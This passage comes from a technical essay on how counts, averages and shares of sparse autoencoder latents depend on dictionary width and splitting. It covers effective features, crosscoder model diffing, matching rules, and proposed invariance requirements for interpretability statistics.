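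The average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latent directions was a better guide, as it was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs were also best at recognizing concepts from a few latents when L0 was around 200. However, some of the similarity curves were nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so the method is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding the best one.

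The correct L0 depends on the dictionary. On coloured shapes, an SAE with six latents needs an L0 of 2, and one with nine needs an L0 of 1. L0 therefore measures how many latents a particular SAE uses per token. It measures how many features the model uses per token only if latents and features correspond one to one.

### Effective features

Bereska and colleagues avoid the sharp boundary between alive and dead by weighting latents. If $p_i$ is the activation share of latent $i$, the effective number of features is

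$$F = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i .$$

If $n$ latents have equal shares, $F = n$. If three latents have shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, $F$ is about 2.83. A latent that hardly ever fires adds almost nothing to $F$. The paper's formula uses raw activations, so $F$ is unaffected by rescaling only if all the directions have the same length. The definition of activation share used here ensures that they do.

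Now split latent $i$ exactly into $m$ latents with equal shares. Its term in $H$ becomes

$$-m \cdot \frac{p_i}{m} \log \frac{p_i}{m} = -p_i \log p_i + p_i \log m .$$

$H$ therefore rises by $p_i \log m$, and the new value is

$$F' = m^{p_i} F .$$

In the example, splitting the largest latent in two multiplies $F$ by $2^{1/2}$, from 2.83 to 4, as it should with four equal latents. Splitting a latent with a share of 0.001 into ten raises $F$ by only 0.2%. If we split every latent evenly into $m$, the increases in $H$ add up to $\log m$, because the shares sum to 1, and so

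$$F' = mF .$$

Both the number of alive latents and $F$ belong to a family of measures from ecology called Hill numbers:

$${}^{q}D = \Bigl(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Bigr)^{1/(1-q)} .$$

Setting $q = 0$ gives the number of alive latents, and letting $q$ approach 1 gives $F$. Larger values of $q$ give more weight to common latents. Splitting every latent evenly into $m$ multiplies the sum by $m^{1-q}$, so it multiplies every Hill number by $m$. No choice of $q$ prevents splitting from changing the count, although a diversity measure that also accounts for similarity between latents might.

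$F$ measures how evenly a particular SAE spreads its activation over its latents. Bereska and colleagues interpret it as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. But we can double $F$ by splitting every latent in two, without changing the network, so $F$ can't be a property of the network alone.

### How well effective features track the truth

That may still be a good proxy if training avoids needless splits. To test this, Bereska and colleagues built 100 toy networks that squeezed 20 features through five neurons, and varied how often the features were active. They calculated a reference value for each network directly from its weights, then trained an SAE with 40 latents on its activations. The SAEs' values of $F$ had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values.

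This is good evidence that $F$ can rank small, similar networks, but it doesn't show that its values are the right size, since doubling every value would leave the correlation at 0.94. The correlation also weakened for very large dictionaries, which the researchers attribute to splitting.

Better evidence about size comes from small transformers that reverse or sort a short sequence. SAEs with 100 latents gave about 12 effective features for reversing and 10 for sorting, whether the researchers compiled the network from a program or trained it from scratch. The networks performed worse when compressed into fewer dimensions than they had effective features, so the effective number matched a limit that the researchers could observe without the SAE.

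In the experiments on logical tasks described earlier, $F$ stopped growing with dictionary size when the sparsity penalty was strong enough. The penalty can't fully explain this plateau, because an exact split leaves the L1 penalty unchanged whatever its coefficient. Something else in training must also have prevented such splits, and we can't assume it will do so in a language model.

The main text of Bereska and colleagues' paper reports the reduction mentioned earlier, from 21,000 active latents to 5,600 effective ones, for the second MLP layer of Pythia-70M. A figure caption in the same paper gives a peak of 10,000 for this layer, or 20 times its 512 neurons, while 5,600 is only 11 times. The paper does not explain the difference, so the effective count is uncertain by nearly a factor of two even before we consider other dictionaries.

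### The same settings for both networks

Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that absolute values of $F$ depend on the dictionary. They recommend comparisons instead, because "networks analyzed under identical configurations yield meaningful relative differences". Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. $F$ depends on the network and on the settings of the SAE.
2. Both networks get an SAE with the same settings.
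3. Changing the settings multiplies $F$ by the same factor for both networks.
4. So the ratio between the two values doesn't depend on the settings, and describes the networks.

In symbols, step 3 assumes that $F(M, c) = g(c)\,\varphi(M)$ for a network $M$ and settings $c$. The factor $g(c)$ then cancels out of the ratio of two networks' counts at the same settings. To tell which network has more features, we need only assume that changing the settings never reverses the order.

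The argument is valid, and its first step is clearly true. The second step is ambiguous, because "the same settings" can mean the same number of latents or the same ratio of latents to neurons. In their experiments on adversarial training (training a network on inputs altered to mislead it), Bereska and colleagues gave every SAE four times as many latents as the layer had neurons. A layer with 8 neurons got 32 latents, and one with 512 got 2,048. Since $F$ can't exceed the number of latents, its maximum possible value was much higher for the larger layer.

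Comparing a network with an adversarially trained copy of itself avoids this ambiguity. In such comparisons, adversarial training as much as doubled $F$ on two-class tasks and lowered it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. But these results still depend on step 3. If latents with a total share of $s$ each split evenly into $m$, $F$ grows by a factor of $m^s$, which is the same for both networks only if $s$ is the same. Adversarial training might change the activations so that more latents are worth splitting. Repeating the measurements at several widths would show whether this happens.

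Sharing a single dictionary between two models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that learns one set of latents for two models, with a separate direction for each model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) applies crosscoders to a language model before and after chat training. With an L1 penalty, 3,176 latents appeared to exist only in the chat model, but most were not specific to it, so the count greatly overstated what chat training had added. In some cases the penalty had shrunk the original model's direction to zero, although the latent would have been useful there. In others, different latents carried the same information for the original model. A crosscoder that directly limited the number of active latents made few such errors.

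### A comparison that reverses

A hypothetical example shows how step 3 can fail. Model A has 50 discrete features, which need one latent each, and one continuous feature, which uses a tenth of the latents in an SAE of any width. Model B has 80 discrete features, which also need one latent each. We train SAEs of the same width on both models, and any leftover latents are dead.

| Width | Alive latents, model A | Alive latents, model B |
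|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 + 20 = 70 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 50 + 100 = 150 | 80 |

B appears to have more features at a width of 200, but A appears to have almost twice as many at 1,000. The order changes at 300, where both have 80 alive latents. Each comparison uses identical settings for the two models, and the models are the same at every width.

The number of effective features, $F$, is more robust here, but splitting can still change which model ranks higher. Suppose the latents for the discrete features all have equal shares of the activation, and the latents for the continuous feature have equal shares among themselves. If all 51 of A's features have equal shares, $F$ rises only from 54 to 56, and B stays ahead with 80. If the continuous feature instead has half of the activation, $F$ rises from 63 to 141. At a width of 1,000, A overtakes B whenever the continuous feature has more than about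 13% of the total activation.

The example depends on the continuous feature taking a fixed share of the dictionary. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* reports simulations in which some continuous features instead stopped at two latents per dimension. If A's feature were a circle that behaved this way, A would have 54 alive latents at both widths, and the comparison would hold. In the same paper's allocation model, a continuous feature can also take more than a tenth of the dictionary, and the number of discovered features, $D(N)$, then falls far behind the number of latents.

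### What would settle it for real models

The most direct test is to train dictionaries of several widths on both models and see whether the counts grow by the same factor. In the study by Gerasimov and colleagues, the numbers of stable latents grow by different factors. At a width of 16,384, layer 7 of Pythia 160M has more stable latents than layer 4 of GPT-2, but at 65,536 it has fewer. Stable latents are only some of the alive ones, and we don't know whether continuous features caused the reversal. Still, the choice of width can evidently change which of two real models has the higher count, even when both get dictionaries of the same width.

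Testing the mechanism in the example requires a known continuous feature. The model behaves like A if the number of latents for that feature keeps growing in proportion to the dictionary size, but not if the number levels off.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found evidence against this worry in one such case. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks its position in a line of text to predict where the line will end. They found ten latents that each respond to a range of positions and together cover lines of up to 150 characters. Dictionaries of three sizes had latents with very similar ranges, and Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the ever-finer tiling predicted by the allocation model does not occur here.

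They did find a different kind of splitting. Three latents responded to roughly the same range of positions, but one was active for lines of any width, another was more active for long lines, and the third was more active near the end of the line. The evidence suggests that the division of position itself is stable, but not that the number of latents involving position is fixed.

A broader test would need a reliable way to find all the latents that belong to one continuous feature. A search for nearly identical directions may miss many of them. Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of grouping latents for colours, days and temperatures. Similarity of direction failed to separate the three groups, but statistics on which latents tend to fire together or separately worked well. The test used only three latents per concept, but it weakens the earlier evidence against tiling in Gemma Scope,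 which was that few latents have nearly identical directions. Applying the firing statistics to autoencoders of increasing width would show whether the groups keep growing.

Bereska and colleagues suggest treating latents that always fire together as pieces of one feature. This would catch duplicates but miss exact splits, whose pieces never fire together. The statistics from Bhalla and colleagues are more promising because they also detect latents that exclude each other.

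### Coastlines

Bereska and colleagues compare the growth of feature counts to the measurement of a coastline, a problem that Benoit Mandelbrot made famous in 1967. A shorter ruler follows more of the bays and headlands, so it gives a greater length. For many coasts, the length measured with a ruler of length $\varepsilon$ is roughly

$$L(\varepsilon) = c\, \varepsilon^{1-D} ,$$

where $D$ is 1 for a smooth coast and larger for a ragged one.

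A coast's length measured with a 10-kilometre ruler is well defined, but which of two coasts is longer can depend on the ruler. Suppose that with a 100-kilometre ruler, a smooth coast measures 1,000 kilometres and a ragged one with $D = 1.25$ measures 800. With a 10-kilometre ruler, the smooth coast still measures 1,000 kilometres, but the ragged one measures about 1,420. Both comparisons are correct, but we learn more from $D$, which describes how the length grows as the ruler shrinks.

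We can treat counts of latents the same way. In the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, the number of alive latents grew roughly as the 0.7th power of the width, both when the width increased from one million to four million and when it increased from four million to 34 million. This exponent may depend on how the dictionaries were trained. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents, and if every latent were alive, the exponent would be exactly 1. A growth rate can be a finding about the model only if it stays the same under different training methods.

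The analogy is imperfect because a ruler has the same length on every coast, while a dictionary of 16,384 latents may describe one model in fine detail and another only coarsely. It is better to specify the resolution by fixing the reconstruction error and L0, then count the latents in the smallest dictionary that achieves both. Splits and duplicates can't inflate this number, because it is a minimum over all dictionaries. Training gives only an upper bound, since a smaller dictionary might exist that training failed to find.

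If the error falls as $L = A n^{-\alpha}$, the required number of latents is

$$n = (A/L)^{1/\alpha} .$$

With $\alpha = 0.181$, the value for one layer of GPT-4, halving the error takes about 46 times as many latents. Zaher and colleagues found that the exponent differs between layers, so which of two layers has the higher count could again depend on the chosen error. At six layers with enough widths to estimate it, they also fitted an error floor, the error that would remain at a given L0 however many latents were added. If such a floor exists, no dictionary at that L0 can reach an error below it, and the count for any such error is undefined. Where the count is defined, it measures how hard the activations are to approximate, which is a property of the model but not a number of features.

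### Species

Biologists have a related problem, because the more animals they catch, the more species they find. One solution, called rarefaction, is to compare two places at the same sample size. Another, the subject of *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026), is to estimate how many species are missing from the sample. The paper cites an attempt to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew.

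For an SAE, the sample is the text on which we check whether latents fire. We find more alive latents as we check more text, up to the width of the dictionary, and rarefaction can correct for differences in the amount of text. The effective number of features needs less correction, because latents rare enough to be missed contribute little to it. In Pythia-70M, $F$ levelled off after about 20,000 samples.

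Widening the dictionary, unlike collecting more samples, can split one feature into several, much as a biologist who draws finer distinctions might divide one species of beetle into three. A longer species list could then mean a richer forest or just a different classification, and we couldn't tell which by catching more beetles.

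## What an average or a share per feature measures

Dividing by the number of latents cancels the effect of dictionary size only if widening the dictionary multiplies every kind of latent by the same factor. If some latents split more than others, an average over latents shifts toward those that split most.

### Equal weight for every latent

Suppose a dictionary has two latents with interpretability scores of 0.6 and 0.9, so that the average is 0.75. Now split the second latent exactly into three, each of which keeps the score of 0.9. The average becomes

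$$\frac{0.6 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9}{4} = 0.825 ,$$

although the SAE reconstructs everything as before. Splitting the first latent into three instead would give 0.675. With enough splits, we could bring the average as close as we like to either 0.6 or 0.9, so a rival dictionary with an average of 0.8 could win or lose.

An average weighted by activation share doesn't have this problem. Say each of the two original latents has half of the total activation. The three pieces then divide the second half among themselves, in shares $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, and the weighted average is

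$$0.5 \times 0.6 + (p_1 + p_2 + p_3) \times 0.9 = 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.75 .$$

It is also unaffected by duplication, because the activations of the two copies add up to the old activation. Weighting by how often a latent fires would work equally well for exact splits, but it would count a duplicated latent twice, since both copies fire whenever the original would have.

A share can change depending on whether each latent counts equally or in proportion to its use. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained a single dictionary for four language models and measured how well each latent's activations agree between models. The correlation was above 0.5 for 86% of latents, but those latents accounted for 96% of all the times a model used a latent, because the latents that agree poorly are mostly rare. About 3% of latents had a correlation near zero, and they made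 up 0.1% of use.

Weighting removes only part of the effect of splitting, because real latents seldom keep their score when they split. A latent that responds to two unrelated patterns may be hard to describe, while a separate latent for each would be easy. If the latent with a score of 0.6 split into two latents with scores of 0.8, the weighted average would rise from 0.75 to 0.85. This increase comes from the scores, not the weights. Both effects could contribute to Karvonen and colleagues' finding that average interpretability rises with width.

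Population weights fully corrected the averages for Washington because a tract's non-white share is itself an average over residents. A latent's interpretability score depends on how well one description covers all its activations together, rather than being an average over them, so a weighted average of the scores can still change when the same activations are divided differently among latents.

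### When two latents count as a match

The share of latents that have a match depends on the matching rule as well as on the dictionaries. For example, if each latent in a dictionary of 1,000 is split into exactly two, the share of the 2,000 new latents that match one in the original depends on the rule used.

| Matching rule | Share with a match |
|---|---|
| Each latent takes its nearest neighbour, and partners may repeat | 100% |
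| One-to-one | 50% |
| Nearest neighbour, but latents that share a partner drop out | 0% |

All three answers follow correctly from their rules. Letting several latents match the same partner made little difference when researchers compared SAEs of the same width with different seeds, but it can double the share of latents with a match when the widths differ. If we instead measure the share of the original 1,000 latents that have a match, one-to-one matching gives 100%.

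The similarity threshold doesn't matter in this example, because the pieces of an exact split have the same direction as the original. Real pieces usually drift apart. Suppose a latent with direction $d$ becomes two latents that point along $d + tu$ and $d - tu$, where $u$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $d$. Each has a cosine similarity of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+t^2}}$$

with the original, which is 0.89 for $t = 0.5$. If every latent splits this way, a nearest-neighbour match finds all of the new latents at a threshold of 0.7 and none at 0.9.

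At a threshold of 0.7, each piece counts as the same as the original latent, but the two pieces don't count as the same as each other, because their similarity is only 0.6. Two things identical to a third must be identical to each other, so latents that pass the threshold aren't necessarily the same feature. We can use a threshold to find similar latents, but not to sort them into distinct features to count.

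Directions from different models lie in different spaces, so researchers often match latents by when they fire. This makes the result sensitive even to exact splits. Let a rare latent with activation $f$ split into $m$ pieces, each with an equal part of the total squared activation. A piece $f'$ equals $f$ on its own inputs and is zero elsewhere, so its correlation with the original is approximately

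$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f f']}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f^2]\, \mathbb{E}[f'^2]}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[f'^2]}{\mathbb{E}[f^2]}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} .$$

That is 0.71 for two pieces, 0.5 for four and 0.1 for a hundred, although every piece still points in the original direction.

The rule for choosing pairs also changes the measured agreement. Ognev and colleagues compared two SAEs trained on the same Qwen3 model with different seeds. The median correlation was 0.77 when they paired each latent with its best match in the other SAE, and 0.87 when they included only pairs in which each latent was the other's best match.

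### Do different models learn the same features?

Research on universality asks whether different models represent the same things, and its results depend on the rules for pairing features and removing pairs. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared models within the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families. They paired each feature with the one in the other model whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. They then removed pairs with a correlation below 0.1, pairs that responded to punctuation or had no common keyword, and many-to-one pairs. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

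Lan and colleagues tested whether the latents in these pairs are arranged similarly in both models. Their main measure, SVCCA, is based on linear combinations in the two spaces that vary together, and a perfect correspondence scores 1. Layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.70, while random pairings of the same latents scored 0.009. This is good evidence that the two models share part of the arrangement.

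When Lan and colleagues used their own SAEs, trained on 100 million tokens, only 2–4% of feature pairs survived the filters. With published SAEs, some of them trained on about 8 billion tokens, 20–30% survived. They attribute the difference to the quality of the SAEs. Because the share depends heavily on how well the SAEs were trained, a share of 20% doesn't imply that the models have 20% of their features in common.

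Removing many-to-one pairs usually changed the SVCCA scores only slightly, but for one pair of layers in the Pythia models it raised the score from 0.03 to 0.35. Lan and colleagues suspect that such pairs are noise. Some may be, but we would also expect these pairs if one SAE had split a latent that the other had kept whole. Removing them would then exclude exactly the features that the two SAEs divide differently. Lan and colleagues saw no clear trend when they varied the width and did not test for splitting.

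### A fixed threshold and a larger dictionary

A share can also be the fraction of latents that pass some test, such as the test for concentrated attention in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*. An attention head controls how much information moves to one token (the query) from each of the others (the keys). The test uses each latent in turn as the query and all latents as the keys. It calculates a score for each key from the model's weights, then divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. A latent is a "query specialist" if its ten largest results add up to more than 0.95 in at least one head.

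On average across layers, 53.82% of latents pass for Gemma 2 9B, whose SAEs have 16,384 latents, and 9.75% pass for Llama 3.1 8B, whose SAEs have 32,768. The paper suggests several reasons for this gap, one of which is that splitting dilutes each latent's signal. Suppose one latent has the direction $x$, and a larger dictionary represents the same vector with two latents that have the directions $\alpha x$ and $(1-\alpha)x$. The scores are proportional to the direction, so the first of the new latents has the scores

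$$s' = \alpha s .$$

Because the test uses exponentials, a modest reduction in the scores can have a large effect. If ten keys have a score of 12 and the other 16,374 have a score of 0, the ten keys receive 99% of the attention. Halving all the scores reduces their share to 20%, and the latent fails the test.

The derivation leaves out the method's step of rescaling every direction to a standard length. After this step, $\alpha x$ and $x$ are the same vector, so the dilution disappears. Dilution can still occur if the new latents point in different directions. For example, if $x$ is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length that contribute equally to a score, each vector alone scores only 0.71 times as high as $x$ after rescaling. The ten keys then receive about 75% of the attention, which still isn't enough to pass.

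Exact splitting would also lower the pass rate because the test always counts ten keys. If every latent splits in two, a latent's top ten keys become twenty. The twenty still receive 99% of the attention, but the top ten now receive only half of that. A latent that concentrates on one or two keys would still pass.

The paper also points out that the same number of specialists would make up a smaller percentage of a larger dictionary. This can't be the main reason, because the percentages correspond to about 8,800 specialists per layer in Gemma and 3,200 in Llama. Other suggested reasons are that each latent in the larger dictionary competes with twice as many others, and that Llama may use more of its latents in later layers, which the test doesn't examine. We can't separate these explanations because the comparison changes both the model and the width. Running the test on SAEs of several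 widths for one model would at least measure the effect of width.

Another test in the same paper shows how much a comparison between models can depend on the threshold. It checks whether the ten tokens most likely to activate a latent have similar spellings and meanings, and whether a few of them dominate. The cutoffs are percentiles of the scores in one layer of each model. At the most lenient setting tested, 48.8% of latents pass for Gemma 2 2B and 12.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. At the strictest, Llama is slightly ahead, with 3.2% against 2.7%. The pattern across each model's layers changes less, especially when the cutoffs move moderately, so the paper's conclusions about depth are more reliable than a ranking of the models would be.

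### The effect of the top $k$ latents

Switching off a fixed number of latents has a similar weakness. If $n$ latents contribute equally to representing a concept, switching off $k$ of them removes only $k/n$ of it. Suppose a small dictionary represents gender with 20 latents, and a larger one splits each of them into four. Switching off 20 latents removes the whole representation of gender from the small dictionary but only a quarter of it from the larger one.

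How the remaining three quarters of the signal are distributed depends on the kind of split. After exact splits, the signal disappears on some inputs and stays intact on the rest. After duplication, every input keeps three quarters of the signal, which may be enough for a classifier to work as well as before. Karvonen and colleagues chose to switch latents off because it is a demanding test. Turning up a few latents can change a model's behaviour even if many others also represent the concept, but removing the concept completely requires finding every latent that represents it.

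Their sparse probing test has the smallest possible budget, since they concentrate on the single latent that best identifies a concept. If half of the test examples contain the concept and one latent fires on exactly those, its accuracy is 100%. After an even split into $m$ pieces, the best piece catches only $1/m$ of the positive examples, and its accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right) ,$$

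or 75% for two pieces and 55% for ten. In practice, Karvonen and colleagues found that scores on this test stayed within a narrow range across widths. The tested concepts may therefore not split this evenly, although the test is also noisy.

### Latents that seem to belong to one model

Crosscoders avoid matching altogether, because each latent has a single activation and a separate direction in each model. To find out what chat training added to a model, researchers compare the lengths of the two directions:

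$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert\right)}\right) .$$

A value of 1 means that the latent has no direction in the base model, and 0.5 means that its base and chat directions are equally long. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* counts a latent as "chat-only" at 0.9 or above, so its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

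The L1 penalty makes this number misleading in the two ways mentioned earlier. The paper calls the first, a base direction shrunk to zero, "complete shrinkage". Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and strength $b$ in the base model whenever the latent fires with activation 1. If $\ell$ is the length of the base direction, its part of the loss is

$$(b - \ell)^2 + \lambda \ell ,$$

which is smallest at $\ell = b - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a concept with a strength of 0.2 in the base model gets a base direction of length zero. The latent has $\Delta = 1$, although the concept exists in both models.

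In "latent decoupling", a crosscoder learns two latents, one for each model, for a concept that both models represent in the same way. The penalties on the two latents, $f \lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert$ and $f \lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert$, add up to the penalty on a single shared latent, $f(\lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert)$. This resembles an exact split, except that it divides a latent between models instead of between inputs. If 10 of 100 shared concepts decouple, the crosscoder has 90 shared latents and 20 that seem specific to one model. We would conclude that 18% of the latents differ between the models, even though both models represent all 100 concepts in the same way.

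To detect both problems, the researchers go back to the activations. They find the multiple $\beta$ of a chat-only latent's contribution that best fits the base model's activations $h^{\text{base}}$:

$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_x \lVert \beta f(x)\, d^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x) \rVert^2 .$$

They do the same for the chat model and divide the first result by the second. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They repeat the calculation on the crosscoder's error to detect shrinkage and on its reconstruction to detect decoupling. In the decoupling test, many supposedly chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder had ratios as high as those of shared latents.

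BatchTopK crosscoders keep a fixed number of the largest activations across a batch. They have no direct penalty on length, and using two latents where one would do takes up two of the available places. Later work, including *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), has adopted them for this reason. They make individual labels more reliable, but a concept that chat training really did add still counts ten times if it splits into ten latents.

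Researchers also draw the line between shared and specific latents in different places. Take a latent whose directions have lengths of 1 and 0.7, so that $\Delta = 0.65$. Under the cutoffs for chat training above, it is neither shared nor specific, because a shared latent must fall between 0.4 and 0.6. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) counts it as shared, because its range is 0.3 to 0.7. The paper compares an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. It found 18,940 shared latents but no clear gaps between shared and specific ones, so moving the cutoffs would change the count. Clear gaps would not be enough to justify the cutoffs either, since the L1 crosscoder for chat training produced three clearly separated peaks that were largely an artifact of its loss.

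Some crosscoders reserve latents in advance for one model or for both. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) notes that many latents that can reconstruct only one of the models still represent concepts that both models have. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) tests a design that instead reserves 10% of the dictionary for shared latents, which have the same direction in both models and a weaker sparsity penalty. The researcher chooses the number of reserved latents, so that number is not a finding about the models.

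### One dictionary for four models

SharedSAE makes all the models use the same latents. Ognev and colleagues trained it on four models with between one and two billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share a dictionary of 32,768 latents. To measure how many models use a latent, the researchers let each model choose its own 128 latents per token, count the number of tokens $n_m$ on which model $m$ chooses the latent, and calculate

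$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_m n_m\right)^2}{\sum_m n_m^2} .$$

This is the Hill number with $q = 2$, applied to models instead of latents. It equals 4 if all four models use the latent equally often, and 1 if only one model uses it.

Most latents scored close to 4, but many unrelated latents that are equally common in all four models would too. Ognev and colleagues checked this by shuffling latents of similar frequency. Their two measures of balanced use had chance levels of 3.65 and 3.43, compared with observed values of 3.88 and 3.90. The difference is clear but much smaller than it would seem from the observed values alone. The correlation between activations is better evidence, because its chance level is about zero and its median was 0.79 even when each model chose its latents independently.

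Splitting can lower $N_{\text{eff}}$ without any change in the models. Imagine two models that each use a latent for French on 100 tokens, so that $N_{\text{eff}} = 2$. One model uses it on 90 tokens of news and 10 of fiction, and the other on 10 of news and 90 of fiction. If the dictionary splits French into news and fiction, each new latent has

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{100^2}{90^2 + 10^2} \approx 1.22 .$$

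The coarser dictionary suggests that the models share a feature, and the finer one suggests that each has mostly its own.

Shares computed from SharedSAE also depend on the denominator and on the amount of text. All four models used the same 10,776 latents on at least 0.1% of tokens. These make up 79% of the latents that reached this frequency in any model, but 33% of the whole dictionary. When the sample grew from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, 22% of the latents that had seemed specific to one model remained specific, while 36% turned out to be shared and 42% fell below the threshold in every model. Of the latents that all four models used, 92% kept that status.

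A shared dictionary makes models easier to compare because any split applies to all of them at once and nobody has to choose a matching rule. But training pushes the models toward the same latents, so some of the agreement is built in. To check for this, Ognev and colleagues trained a dictionary on three of the four models, froze it, and then fitted the fourth model to it, leaving out each model in turn. The agreement was just as high, and reconstruction was on average 98% as good as with a separate SAE for the left-out model. They still warn that the number of latents overstates the number of concepts, since the word "United", for example, has two latents.

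### In defence of the plain average

A plain average is the right measure for questions about the dictionary. Someone who opens latents at random to read their descriptions is equally likely to open each one. In the example at the start, three of the four latents now have a score of 0.9, so this person can expect an average score of 0.825. Weighting by activation share would give the wrong prediction. A plain average also suits anyone who pays for descriptions, since each latent needs its own, however rarely it fires.

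Even among users, the right weights depend on how they find latents. A researcher who looks up the latents active on a particular passage will see common ones more often than rare ones, so an average weighted by firing frequency better reflects the latents that researcher sees. Being useful to someone does not make any of these averages a measure of how interpretable the model's own features are.

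Fixed budgets can be defended in the same way, because the number of latents a person can examine by hand doesn't grow with the dictionary. If a wider SAE spreads gender over 80 latents instead of 20, removing gender takes four times as much work, even if the model represents it the same way.

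## Invariance requirements for interpretability statistics

A statistic meant to describe the model rather than the dictionary should not depend on arbitrary properties of the dictionary. Deciding which properties are arbitrary takes some judgement, so it helps to write the requirements down. The seven below are a new proposal, not an established standard.

A statistic meant to describe a model should

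1. stay the same when we reorder the latents;
2. stay the same when we rescale them;
3. stay the same when we add dead latents;
4. stay the same when we split a latent exactly;
5. change only slightly when a split is nearly exact;
6. put models in the same order at every width in a stated range, provided the SAEs reconstruct the models equally well;
7. change when the dictionary captures information it used to miss.

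After any of the first four changes, every reconstruction is still built from the same amounts of the same directions. We state even the requirements that may look obvious, because such properties have been overlooked before. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, give a similar list for measures of biodiversity and remark that some indices became textbook standards before anyone noticed that they lacked an "obvious" property. In SAE research, Bereska and colleagues tried an older measure of superposition, the sum of a network's squared weights divided by its number of neurons, which changes if we multiply the weights by a constant. It worked well on the weights of their toy networks, but on SAE weights it gave values between 0.1 and 0.7, where they expected values between 1 and 4.

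The fifth requirement is needed because real splits are never exact. A statistic could satisfy the fourth requirement and still be inflated by every split that happens in practice.

We can check the first five requirements mathematically, but the sixth needs experiments. It requires equal reconstruction error because a given width may be larger than one model needs and too small for another. It requires a stated range of widths because no statistic can be expected to work well at unlimited width, where an optimal dictionary may have a latent for nearly every datapoint.

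A constant, such as 42, would meet every requirement except the last. Roberts and colleagues likewise treat usefulness as a separate condition from meaningfulness, since a statement can be true in every unit of measurement and still not help with the decision at hand.

### No function of the number of latents passes

Suppose a statistic $g(n)$ depends only on the number $n$ of alive latents. Take an SAE with $n$ alive latents, at least one of which fires on two or more inputs, and split that latent exactly in two. The SAE now has $n+1$ alive latents, so the fourth requirement demands

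$$g(n+1) = g(n) .$$

We can construct such an SAE for every $n \geq 1$. Therefore $g(1) = g(2) = g(3) = \dots$, and $g$ is constant.

Taking the logarithm of the number of latents $n$, or dividing it by the number of neurons, doesn't make it invariant to splits, because the result still depends on $n$. Per-feature normalization fails for the same reason. If an exact split leaves a nonzero total $X$ unchanged, it still changes $X/n$ to $X/(n+1)$.

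The proof doesn't rule out counts that use more than $n$, such as the number of chemical elements with a latent of their own.

### What a passing statistic can depend on

Many statistics use only each latent's direction $d_i$ and average activation $\mathbb{E}[f_i]$. If such a statistic meets the first four requirements, it can depend only on how the total activation is distributed over directions.

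To prove this, we simplify the dictionary step by step without changing the statistic. Rescaling lets us give every direction unit length, so that latent $i$ has the direction $u_i = d_i / \lVert d_i \rVert$ and the activation

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}[f_i]\, \lVert d_i \rVert .$$

We can then remove every latent with $a_i = 0$, since adding it back would be adding a dead latent.

Now suppose two of the remaining latents have the same direction $u$ and activations $a$ and $b$. We want to replace them with one latent that has direction $u$ and activation $a + b$. If the two fire on separate inputs, they could have come from an exact split of that single latent, so the replacement is allowed. It is also allowed if they sometimes fire together, because the statistic depends only on directions and average activations, so its value is the same as if they fired separately.

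Merging all such pairs leaves an unordered list of distinct directions, with an amount of activation for each. The statistic has the same value for any two SAEs with the same list, which completes the proof. Conversely, any statistic that depends only on this list is invariant under the four changes, because none of them alters the list. Duplication doesn't alter it either, so invariance to duplication doesn't need to be a separate requirement.

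Dividing the amounts by their total turns them into activation shares $p_i$. This lets us compare models whose activations differ in overall size.

A nearly exact split moves some activation through a small angle, or a small share of it through a larger angle. The fifth requirement therefore becomes continuity, meaning that a small movement of activation over directions must change the statistic only slightly. We need this to rule out statistics such as the number of *different* directions among the alive latents. An exact split doesn't change that number, because the pieces share one direction. But if the pieces differ by even a thousandth of a degree, the number rises by one, and in a real SAE it would nearly always equal the number of alive latents.

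The proof does not cover L0, because L0 depends on how many latents fire at once. An exact split leaves L0 unchanged, but a nearly exact split can change it. Suppose a latent for French fires on one token in ten and splits into one latent for French news and one for French fiction, each of which also activates at 0.001 on the other's tokens. The reconstruction hardly changes, but the contribution to L0 doubles from 0.1 to 0.2.

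### Averages, effective rank and transport distance

The simplest statistics that pass the first five requirements are activation-weighted averages

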